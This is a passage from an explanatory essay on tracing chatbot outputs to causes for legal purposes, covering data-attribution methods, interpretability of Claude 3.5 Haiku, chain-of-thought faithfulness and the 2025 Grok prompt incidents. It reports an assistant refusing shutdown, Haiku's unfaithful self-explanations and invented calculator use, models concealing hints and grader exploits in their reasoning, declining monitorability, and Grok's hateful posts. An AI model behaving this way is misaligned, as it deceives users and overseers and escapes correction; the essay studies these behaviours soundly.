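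One of their tests used an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to keep existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models draw on training text at a more abstract level. If they are right, text matching will miss more of the passages that influence an answer as models grow.

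The study also found that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical answers do not come from memorising a handful of documents. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell almost to zero.

This was an important advance, but it is weak evidence about causes. The researchers searched only part of the training data. They calculated influence for models that had completed only the first stage of training, although the refusal to be shut down came from an assistant with further training. They compared their estimates with the effect of giving a passage slightly more weight while holding the finished model close to its existing weights and outputs. They did not compare them with the results of retraining a model without the passage, which is the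 comparison a court would want.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Other researchers' results were discouraging at first. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian and to fine-tuning that may not have run to completion. They also pointed to a more fundamental problem, which is that a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its output.

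Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, got much better results by computing the influence function exactly. They go back through the record of every training step and work out how a slightly different weight for each document would have changed the final model. To test this, they removed many different random subsets of the training data, retrained the model without each one, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. The correlation is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance. For Gemma-2B, a small Google model, it was 0.97 when they removed 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, while the older methods they tested did no better than chance. The predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20 per cent of the data, for the same reason that the straight-line estimate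 fell short when the 9 was a third of the data.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. Most methods can therefore estimate only what a retrained model would do on average. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, holds the random choices fixed and estimates what a specific model would have done if it had been trained on different data. This estimate is more relevant in law, because someone harmed by a chatbot was harmed by a specific model.

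But tracing a single output in this way takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. That is feasible for a short round of fine-tuning. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which looks at how advocacy on Wikipedia affects the values of language models, used MAGIC on a set of 72 documents. Tracing an output through the full training of a commercial chatbot would take an impractical amount of computation, and it would also require a record of the training that only the developer could have.

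Most tests of methods that need less computation still use small models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, tests its estimates against 100 copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model, each retrained on a different half of the data. A good result would show that a method can predict the effect of removing thousands of passages together, but it would not show what one document did. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data.

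### Invented facts with known sources

Another way to test these methods is to invent the facts. If nobody has ever written about a fictional town, a model can only have learned about it from the documents the researchers gave it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) at Microsoft built a benchmark on this idea. They had three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places, events and concepts that do not exist, and kept 3,537 after removing duplicates and anything that seemed real. They then further trained nine open models, with one to eight billion weights, on these articles and asked each model short questions about them. The task was to work out which article an answer came from, given the question and the answer.

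The benchmark is designed to expose methods that only look for similar wording. Some documents state the same facts in different words and count as correct sources. Others, which the researchers call anti-documents, keep an article's name, topic and much of its wording but omit or change the fact needed for the answer. The researchers also disguised the questions, for instance by placing them inside a role-play or surrounding them with irrelevant text.

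They compared eleven kinds of text search with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines text search with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal state when it reads each article. ScoringModel is a small neural network they trained on answers to questions about other articles, where they knew each answer's source. The table gives the percentage of answers with a correct document in the top ten.

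| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced by a code | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

Even the best method missed the source of more than a fifth of plain questions and more than four fifths of indirect ones, although the collection was small and always contained the correct document. In a real training set, the search would cover billions of documents, and nobody would have answers with known sources to train the scorer on. The benchmark also cannot distinguish a document that supports an answer from one that caused it, because the invented facts have no other sources. Li and colleagues say their methods are meant to help human auditors, not to assign legal or causal responsibility.

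In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution methods work when several documents say the same thing. They taught a model with four billion weights some made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, and varied the number of documents describing each function from 1 to 50. They measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. With one document per function, a popular method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of them. With 50, it found less than 10 per cent. EK-FAC's share fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

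Yu and colleagues trace much of this failure to two details of the calculation. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the usual methods average over all of them, so the useful signal gets lost among the rest. And the usual loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

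where the second loss is based on the odds of the token, $p/(1-p)$. At a probability of 0.99, the usual loss shrinks the token's contribution to a hundredth. This is awkward for copyright disputes, because a memorised song lyric is just the kind of text that a model predicts with near certainty, so these methods could give a low rank to the lyric's own source.

Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The change of loss also helped on a separate benchmark of real facts. The researchers removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy on those facts fell by 8 per cent with TRAK's original ranking and by 40 per cent with the corrected one, so the corrected method was much better at finding documents that affected the model's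 answers. The researchers still urge caution about using such methods in copyright disputes.

### Facts with thousands of sources

Better formulas will not help much if an answer has no single source. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) points out that the same information may appear in many places in the training data, which makes it hard to tell which of them influenced an output. It may be that no single one did on its own. Suppose the training data in the earlier example were 2, 4 and a thousand 9s. The mean is about 8.99, and removing any one of the 9s lowers it by about 0.00001. Removing all of them lowers it to 3. The thousand separate effects add up to only about 0.01, roughly a five-hundredth of the 9s' combined effect. Removing one 9 makes little difference because the others remain, so even an accurate list of individual influences would make it look as if none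 of the 9s mattered.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how much a model's recall of real facts depends on the documents that state them. They trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts for which the text mentioned both halves, such as Warsaw and Poland, at least ten times. It answered 20.5 per cent correctly, about 660 facts. For each of these, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. They then trained a second model on the remaining text. Its accuracy was only 3.2 percentage points lower. It got 261 of the first model's correct answers wrong, but it still got about 400 of them right, as well as some that the first model had got wrong.

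Some of those 400 facts may have survived because the filter missed a sentence. The test was also multiple choice, so the second model could sometimes succeed by elimination. For example, Warsaw was largely gone from the text, so the model was less likely to choose it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But models probably also pick up some facts from related text that never states them outright.

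The researchers then applied influence functions to the 261 facts that did depend on the deleted sentences. On average, no more than 26 per cent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 35 per cent in a second collection of text. Many of the others mentioned only one half, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the relevant construction. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that tracing an answer to the wrong text could lead to "unwarranted blame" and unfair payments. Their models were very small, though, and larger ones may behave differently.

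Courts have dealt with harm that any one of several causes could have produced alone. In *Anderson v Minneapolis, St Paul and Sault Ste Marie Railway*, decided in Minnesota in 1920, a fire for which the railway was responsible may have merged with another fire before burning the claimant's property. Under a strict but-for test, the railway could have escaped liability because the other fire might have done the same damage alone. The court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the loss. That test works for two fires that could each burn down a house, but it is much harder to call one web page among thousands a substantial element in a chatbot's answer.

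### Who needs a source, and for what

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) starts from examples where nobody needs to know the source, such as a model's statement that grass is green, and argues that no single attribution method can suit everyone. A novelist may want to be paid when a model borrows her plot, while an academic may be content with a citation. A reader checking a news story needs to see who reported it, and a user who publishes generated text wants to avoid plagiarism. Such users carry a good deal of risk, since Microsoft's terms for Copilot, for instance, leave them responsible for any infringement.

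They propose that the people affected, or organisations that represent them, should first agree on the use in question and on what attribution is meant to achieve, and only then choose a technical test. One test is whether the output resembles an existing work, another is whether the work causally influenced the model, and the third is whether the developer used the work at all. The third is the easiest to apply if the developer cooperates, and may be all that a general licence fee requires. The choice affects who gets paid. A writer whose style shaped a model without leaving recognisable phrases in its output would get nothing under the first test but might have a claim under the second.

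If hundreds of documents could be the source of an output, Wührl and colleagues would first ask whether the material is distinctive enough to need a source. They would then prefer the oldest document, because otherwise people could earn credit by copying one another. They would also prefer documents that share more of the output's context, and would choose at random if too many remained. These rules are for sharing credit fairly, and a court could not use them to establish which document caused the output.

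Their best real example is a deal between ProRata and an organisation that represents 99 per cent of the Danish news industry. ProRata says its search service shares half its revenue with publishers. The service answers questions from articles it retrieves at the time, so there is no need to search the training data for the source. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) contrasts systems like this, which preserve the link between source and answer, with methods that try to infer a source afterwards. But retrieval identifies only the pages that the model received, and the model may misreport them or add something it learned in training.

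### Using the evidence in court

A long, distinctive match is useful evidence in a copyright case. Claimants usually have to show that the defendant copied their work, and courts often infer copying from access to the work and a close resemblance to it. The training data can prove access, and the match shows the resemblance. The company might reply that the model learned the passage from quotations on other websites, but this may not help it much, because copying from a copy is generally still copying. Copyright protects the way an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself, so a newspaper would not have a copyright claim merely because it proved that a model had learned a fact from its report.

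An influence score would be harder to use as evidence. American federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by asking whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. According to figures from Sindlinger and colleagues, most of the sentences the method ranks highest for a fact do not even mention both halves of it. An expert could reasonably use the scores to decide which documents to examine, but not to show that a particular document more likely than not caused an answer.

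Retraining without a document is much stronger evidence, at least when the model is small and the test is repeated enough times to allow for chance. But it could easily help the defence. If the model still gives a fact after being retrained without any sentence that states it, the company can argue that leaving out the claimant's article would have made no difference, and it can argue the same against the author of every other article.

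A person harmed by a false answer may be able to win compensation without knowing where the words came from, as Moffatt did. The training data could still help her prove fault. If the company trained its model on a website it knew was full of false accusations, and the chatbot repeated one word for word, she could argue that the company chose its data carelessly. If a search of the data found no match, the model might have invented the accusation or reworded one that the search missed.

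Some claims depend on what the company knew. *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) explains that American law gives authors no general right to be named, so some of those suing AI companies rely on a rule against removing copyright information, such as the author's name, from a work. They have to prove that the company knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that removing the information would make infringement easier or help to conceal it. A search of the training data might show that an article was there without its author's name, but the author would need the company's internal records or testimony from its staff to show what the company knew when it removed the name.

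## Explaining how Claude adds two numbers

Even a perfect list of the documents behind an answer would not show what the model had done with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the model's computation. In March 2025, Anthropic published a detailed study of how one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its outputs. One of the examples was the sum 36 + 59.

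### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes Haiku adding 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One path estimates the total, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other path uses only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

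The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but when the researchers traced how Haiku had produced 95 in this conversation, they found that it had instead used the same two paths as before.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of sums that describe carrying, so it gives a similar explanation when a user asks. But training also adjusted its weights until sums came out right, whatever the method. The reply is therefore unfaithful, because it describes how people add instead of how Haiku does. The error is harmless here, but there is no obvious reason why a model would explain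 itself more faithfully when asked why it accused someone of a crime. This is a problem for anyone who offers a chatbot's account of itself as evidence in court.

### How to build an attribution graph

The evidence for the two paths comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and one token of the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

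A language model computes in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from one token to another, and artificial neurons then process the information at each token. Reading the neurons directly doesn't work well, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore build a substitute that is easier to read:

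1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the neurons, using units called features. The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million of them. A penalty during training keeps almost all of them inactive at any moment, so that only about 235 are active on an average token.
2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For addition they could be thorough, and ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
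3. They give Haiku a prompt, in this case "calc: 36+59=", and record which features are active. They copy the attention patterns from Haiku and hold them fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the real neurons, they add an "error node" to make up the difference. With these corrections, the substitute's output on this prompt is exactly the same as Haiku's.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output, and draw these effects as arrows.
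5. They delete the features and arrows that contribute little. This usually removes about nine tenths of the points in the graph and costs about a fifth of the behavior it explains. Finally, they group similar features by hand.

The arrows need only simple arithmetic. If a feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$ on this prompt, then the arrow from $s$ to $t$ is

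$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

$t$ becomes active if the total of the arrows into it passes a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, a "6 plus 9" feature has a threshold of 3 and receives 2 from "ends in 6" and 2 from "ends in 9". Neither input is enough alone, but together they total 4 and activate the feature.

This arithmetic also explains why the model needs a "6 plus 9" feature at all. It might seem simpler to have one feature that responds directly to every pair of digits with a given sum, say 5. But let $T(x,y)$ be the total that such a feature receives from the digits $x$ and $y$. Each digit makes its own separate contribution, so

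$$T(1,4)+T(2,3)=T(1,3)+T(2,4)$$

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature will wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model avoids this with an intermediate step. Some features respond to particular combinations, like entries in a memorised addition table, and feed into features for the result.

### Switching features off

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change features in the real model and see how the output changes. When they set the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their original value, Haiku confidently answered 98. The last digit had changed, but the estimate of the size was still intact. When they did the same to the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the last-digit path still worked as before. Both results fit the claim that the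 paths are largely separate.

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. If Haiku lost the 6 and added 9 to itself, that would explain why its answer ended in 8. But by the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, and it produced 91.

A text with no visible sum provided a better test. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active when Haiku was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995, which Haiku predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This change is hard to explain unless the feature does roughly what its label describes.

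An intervention like this is a "but for" test on a part of the model. Its advantage over retraining without a document is that researchers run it on the same model that produced the output. But the cause it finds is inside the model, and a claimant would still have to connect that cause to something a person did or failed to do.

The tests are also coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually change a group of features at once and often choose the layers where the change has the most effect. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the substitute with the real model more systematically, the two responded similarly one layer after a change, but their responses diverged quickly over later layers.

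### What the substitute leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some failures occur because the method copies the model's attention patterns instead of explaining them. In one test, a user asks what year the Second World War ended and offers three options, and Haiku correctly picks B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show how the model worked out that 1945 was right, because that happened through attention.

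Other failures come from the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled letters, Haiku refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin. For Haiku, the substitute's average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Without corrections, the substitute for a much smaller model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The corrections guarantee that the substitute's output matches the original's, so a match is no evidence that both reached it in the same way.

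The graphs also show only active features by default, although an answer, including a false one, can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he had not written. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said that it could not name one with confidence. The researchers compared prompts about well-known and unknown people and found "can't answer" features that are active by default but are suppressed by features for familiar names. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress them, even though the model could not reliably name his papers. When the researchers strongly inhibited the familiarity features, Haiku declined to answer.

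Something similar may have happened when GPT-4o invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but only OpenAI has the weights needed to check. This kind of explanation identifies a fault that a developer could look for and try to correct, though it doesn't fully explain why the model chose one wrong title over another. A claimant who has to prove negligence could ask whether the developer looked for the fault and tried to correct it.

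In July 2025 Anthropic researchers filled part of the largest gap by extending the method to attention. They divided each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that supplies it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) still places the whole field in its early stages. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) objects that methods based on a model's internals require deep expertise, are difficult to transfer between model designs, and may produce nothing that the people affected can understand.

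Once the substitute exists, a trained researcher can usually get the overall picture from a successful graph in an hour or two, though testing it takes longer. A bigger problem for an investigator than time is that an unsuccessful search proves very little. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because they could easily have missed a problem.

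### Reasoning that anyone can read

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If that reasoning were faithful, an investigator could trace an answer by reading it, without access to the weights.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check, in a few examples, whether Haiku had followed the steps it wrote down. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it carrying out those steps. Haiku could not work out the cosine of 23,423. In one reply it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. In another, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 and reported that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the calculation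 Haiku reported changed to match it.

Researchers can look for this behavior without opening up the model. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose results Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when the hint was there, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. There were six kinds of hint:

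- an opinion about the answer from the user or an expert
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
- a visual pattern in the options
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a clue to what the automatic grader would accept
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so detail did not indicate faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that when further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

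Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The share of these switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a newer DeepSeek model. The share also varied with the kind of hint, and was 79.4 per cent for an answer from unauthorised access but 35.5 per cent for a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

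These percentages are not very stable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's possible explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that his criteria for an acknowledgment were broader, and that the company may have updated the model. The overall average was 69.7 per cent when another AI model judged the reasoning and 82.6 per cent when a method based on keywords and a panel of models did. Some changes of answer may also have been due to chance, since Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, and commercial services can give varying answers even at a temperature of zero. A model would then lose marks for not mentioning a hint that had no effect on it. Still, by every method of counting, the reasoning sometimes left out something that had probably decided the answer.

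Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgment, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Someone harmed by a chatbot's answer would therefore have good reason to ask the company for the reasoning behind it, if the company kept a record. The record might reveal a cause that was missing from the answer, but a cause's absence from the record would be weak evidence that it had no effect.

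Unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside experiments with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on ordinary test questions, including cases where a model argued for the same answer to two contradictory questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative about what models do, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives two likely reasons: models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and later training can make them better at controlling what their reasoning contains.

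In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) conclude that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. Their conclusion is most convincing for an AI agent that works for hours without supervision, because its written reasoning may be the best evidence of why it did what it did. It is less convincing for a claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada, which succeeded without such evidence.

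### Why a complete explanation is too long

Better methods might fill some of these gaps, but Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that they cannot fill all of them. Four conditions, they show, cannot all hold together:

- The AI works in a complex environment, meaning that the right outputs depend on the inputs in a complicated way.
- It performs well.
- People can understand the explanation of its behavior.
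- The explanation is completely faithful.

In the proof, an explanation is "completely faithful" if someone who has it and an input could calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as they liked. What people can understand is hard to define mathematically, so the proof uses length instead. Nobody can take in an extremely long explanation, although a short one can also be baffling.

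Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ a right output and $\ell$ the length of a completely faithful explanation in bits. Ignoring small terms, Suzuki and Wang's inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathrm{PPL}(Y\mid X)\big] + \ell \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y\mid X)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over inputs and right outputs. The perplexity, $\mathrm{PPL}$, is high if the AI gives the right output a low probability, so a good AI makes the first term small. $C(Y\mid X)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces $Y$ when given $X$.

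You can see why this holds by imagining that you want to send the right output to a friend who already has the input. You could send her the explanation, which lets her calculate the AI's probabilities, and then a code for the output based on them. An efficient code uses few bits for likely outputs and more for unlikely ones, about $\log \mathrm{PPL}$ bits in each case. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that turns $X$ into $Y$, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. If the environment is complex and the AI is good, the code is short, so the explanation has to be long.

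A simple count also shows that most rules have no short explanation. Suppose a bank's system approves or refuses a loan based on ten yes/no facts about the applicant. The facts can combine in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways. A rule gives a yes or a no for each combination, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. But there are fewer than $2^{1000}$ strings shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one rule in 16 million can have an explanation that short. A thousand bits is only about 125 typed characters, which is easy to read. With twenty facts, though, explaining most rules takes about a million bits, and with thirty, about a billion.

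Most of these rules are arbitrary tables that no bank would use, whereas a rule like "Refuse anyone with an unpaid debt" takes one line. So the result depends on the environment being complex, which Suzuki and Wang think is unavoidable for systems that produce language or images. That seems right, given how many exceptions and particular facts a chatbot has to handle correctly. In their sense, a completely faithful explanation of GPT-4o already exists, since its weights and the software that runs them determine the probability of every output, but it is far too long for anyone to understand.

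They conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behavior that matter for a given use, and that governments should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The advice is sensible, but a court usually wants to know about one output. An explanation of why the bank refused one applicant doesn't need to cover the other 1,023 entries in the table.

The inequality barely constrains an explanation of a single short answer. A program can always produce an answer by containing it, so $C(Y\mid X)$ is never much more than the length of $Y$, which is about one bit for a yes/no decision. We get a thousand bits only if we treat all 1,024 decisions as one long output. The theorem therefore rules out a short and complete account of a complicated model, but it gives no reason to think that a short explanation of one sentence the model writes is impossible. Attribution graphs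 and written reasoning still have practical difficulties, but these come from the methods, and researchers may be able to reduce them.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

Goethals and colleagues propose a method that explains particular outputs without looking inside the model. It adapts the counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had asked for $16,000 less. The researchers argue that such explanations may become more important because the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

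A chatbot makes this harder in several ways. Its output is text rather than a yes or no, so Goethals and colleagues add a classifier that decides whether the text has some characteristic, such as toxicity or political bias. The order and structure of the words in a prompt matter, so they let the investigator choose whether to test single words, whole sentences or larger pieces. Each piece could be replaced in many ways, and the researchers mostly use underscores, which mark where text was without showing the model what it was.

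Randomness is the most serious difficulty. If the same prompt can produce different answers, one different answer after a change to the prompt doesn't show that the change caused it. The investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often the characteristic appears.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about "the fraud allegations" against a scientist who has never faced any, and the chatbot describes a crime. An investigator runs the prompt 100 times and gets an accusation 60 times. When she masks the word "fraud" and runs it another 100 times, she gets 2 accusations. (These figures are invented.) She can then say that the word "fraud" made an accusation much more likely. A judge could understand that explanation, and the other side could check it. Neither would need the model's weights, but they would need access to the same version of the model.

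This explanation is faithful because it rests on what the model does with each version of the prompt, but it is very incomplete, because changing the prompt shows only how the prompt affects the output. It doesn't explain why the model responds to "fraud" by inventing a crime instead of replying that it knows of no allegations.

Other changes may also remove the accusation, such as masking the scientist's name instead of "fraud", or adding a sentence that tells the chatbot to check its facts. All of these counterfactuals could be true, but they suggest different people to blame. A company would prefer the one about the user's leading question. The scientist could reply that people often ask chatbots leading questions, and that a careful company would have tested for them.

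The user's words are often only a small part of the input. Goethals and colleagues note that the parts tested could include documents, company policies or personal data that a business gives the model, and the same approach would work for sentences in a system prompt. If masking one sentence of the system prompt makes a harmful output disappear, the investigator has found a cause that somebody wrote and the operator could have removed. But users do not normally see the system prompt, so usually only the operator can run that test.

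## Grok's altered instructions in 2025

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran a test of this kind on Grok, its chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X. Grok had been praising Adolf Hitler, and xAI's engineers removed parts of its instructions to see which ones were causing it. Two months earlier the company had blamed another bizarre episode on a change to the system prompt. Both times it named a cause without explaining what the weights were doing.

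### "White genocide" in May

On 14 May, people who asked Grok about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the country's white farmers. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on farmers. Chatbots usually vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever the question. Golbeck concluded from the replies alone that someone had "hard-coded" the response and had made a mistake that triggered it far too often.

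The episode lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and the replies then disappeared from X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes the explanation xAI gave late on Thursday. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It said that an employee had bypassed its review process and that it had reversed the change. It promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every edit.

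But the prompt xAI published was the repaired one. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, the company did not disclose who had altered the prompt or how. According to Grok's replies to users, its instructions were to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", even when a question had nothing to do with it. This account may be right, since Grok could have been copying its system prompt, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had no such text to copy when explaining its own arithmetic. But Grok could also have made up the wording, and outsiders could not check once xAI had changed the prompt back.

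The same week, Grok questioned how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not make clear whether the altered prompt had caused this too.

### Antisemitic posts in July

With the prompts on GitHub, outsiders could watch the next change as it happened. The main events were these, in Pacific time:

- **6 July, 4:01 p.m.** xAI adds lines to the published prompt. One tells Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it can substantiate them.
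- **7 July, about 11 p.m.** An update to other code starts feeding Grok a set of old, discarded instructions.
- **8 July.** Grok posts antisemitic replies. xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line and, 16 hours after the update, disables the bot.
- **11 July.** xAI apologises and explains the cause.
- **15 July.** xAI brings back a prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes replies in which Grok called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character, and presented a Jewish-sounding surname as an explanation for a hateful post. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the "problem", it named Hitler.

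NPR linked all this to the line that xAI had added on 6 July, as did *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). That line was the obvious explanation, because it had appeared in the public record two days before the posts and was gone from it the day they appeared. Yet xAI blamed three other lines, all from the discarded set, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. One was an instruction to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", another was to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

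So the public record was accurate but incomplete, and it may have led careful readers to the wrong line. *The Verge* had noted in its report on the 6 July edit, *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, that xAI might have made other, unpublished changes.

### Why an instruction is easy to trace

An instruction is separate text that an engineer can remove or restore in seconds without changing the model's weights. The company usually records when each version went live. If strange behavior begins soon after an edit and ends when someone reverses it, the edit is probably a but-for cause. In May 2025, all of this evidence suggested that an edit had caused Grok's behavior.

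The July case was harder to trace because xAI made several changes on or soon after 8 July. It removed the published line, stopped Grok from replying, deleted the old instructions and rebuilt the surrounding system, so the end of the posts doesn't show which change mattered. To find the cause, xAI relied on what it called ablations, in which engineers remove one component at a time and see whether the behavior persists. This is the right method, but the company did not say how many prompts it tried or how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the "politically incorrect" prompt returned on 15 July and mentions no second outbreak. This offers a little outside support, since it suggests that the instruction was not enough on its own to cause the posts.

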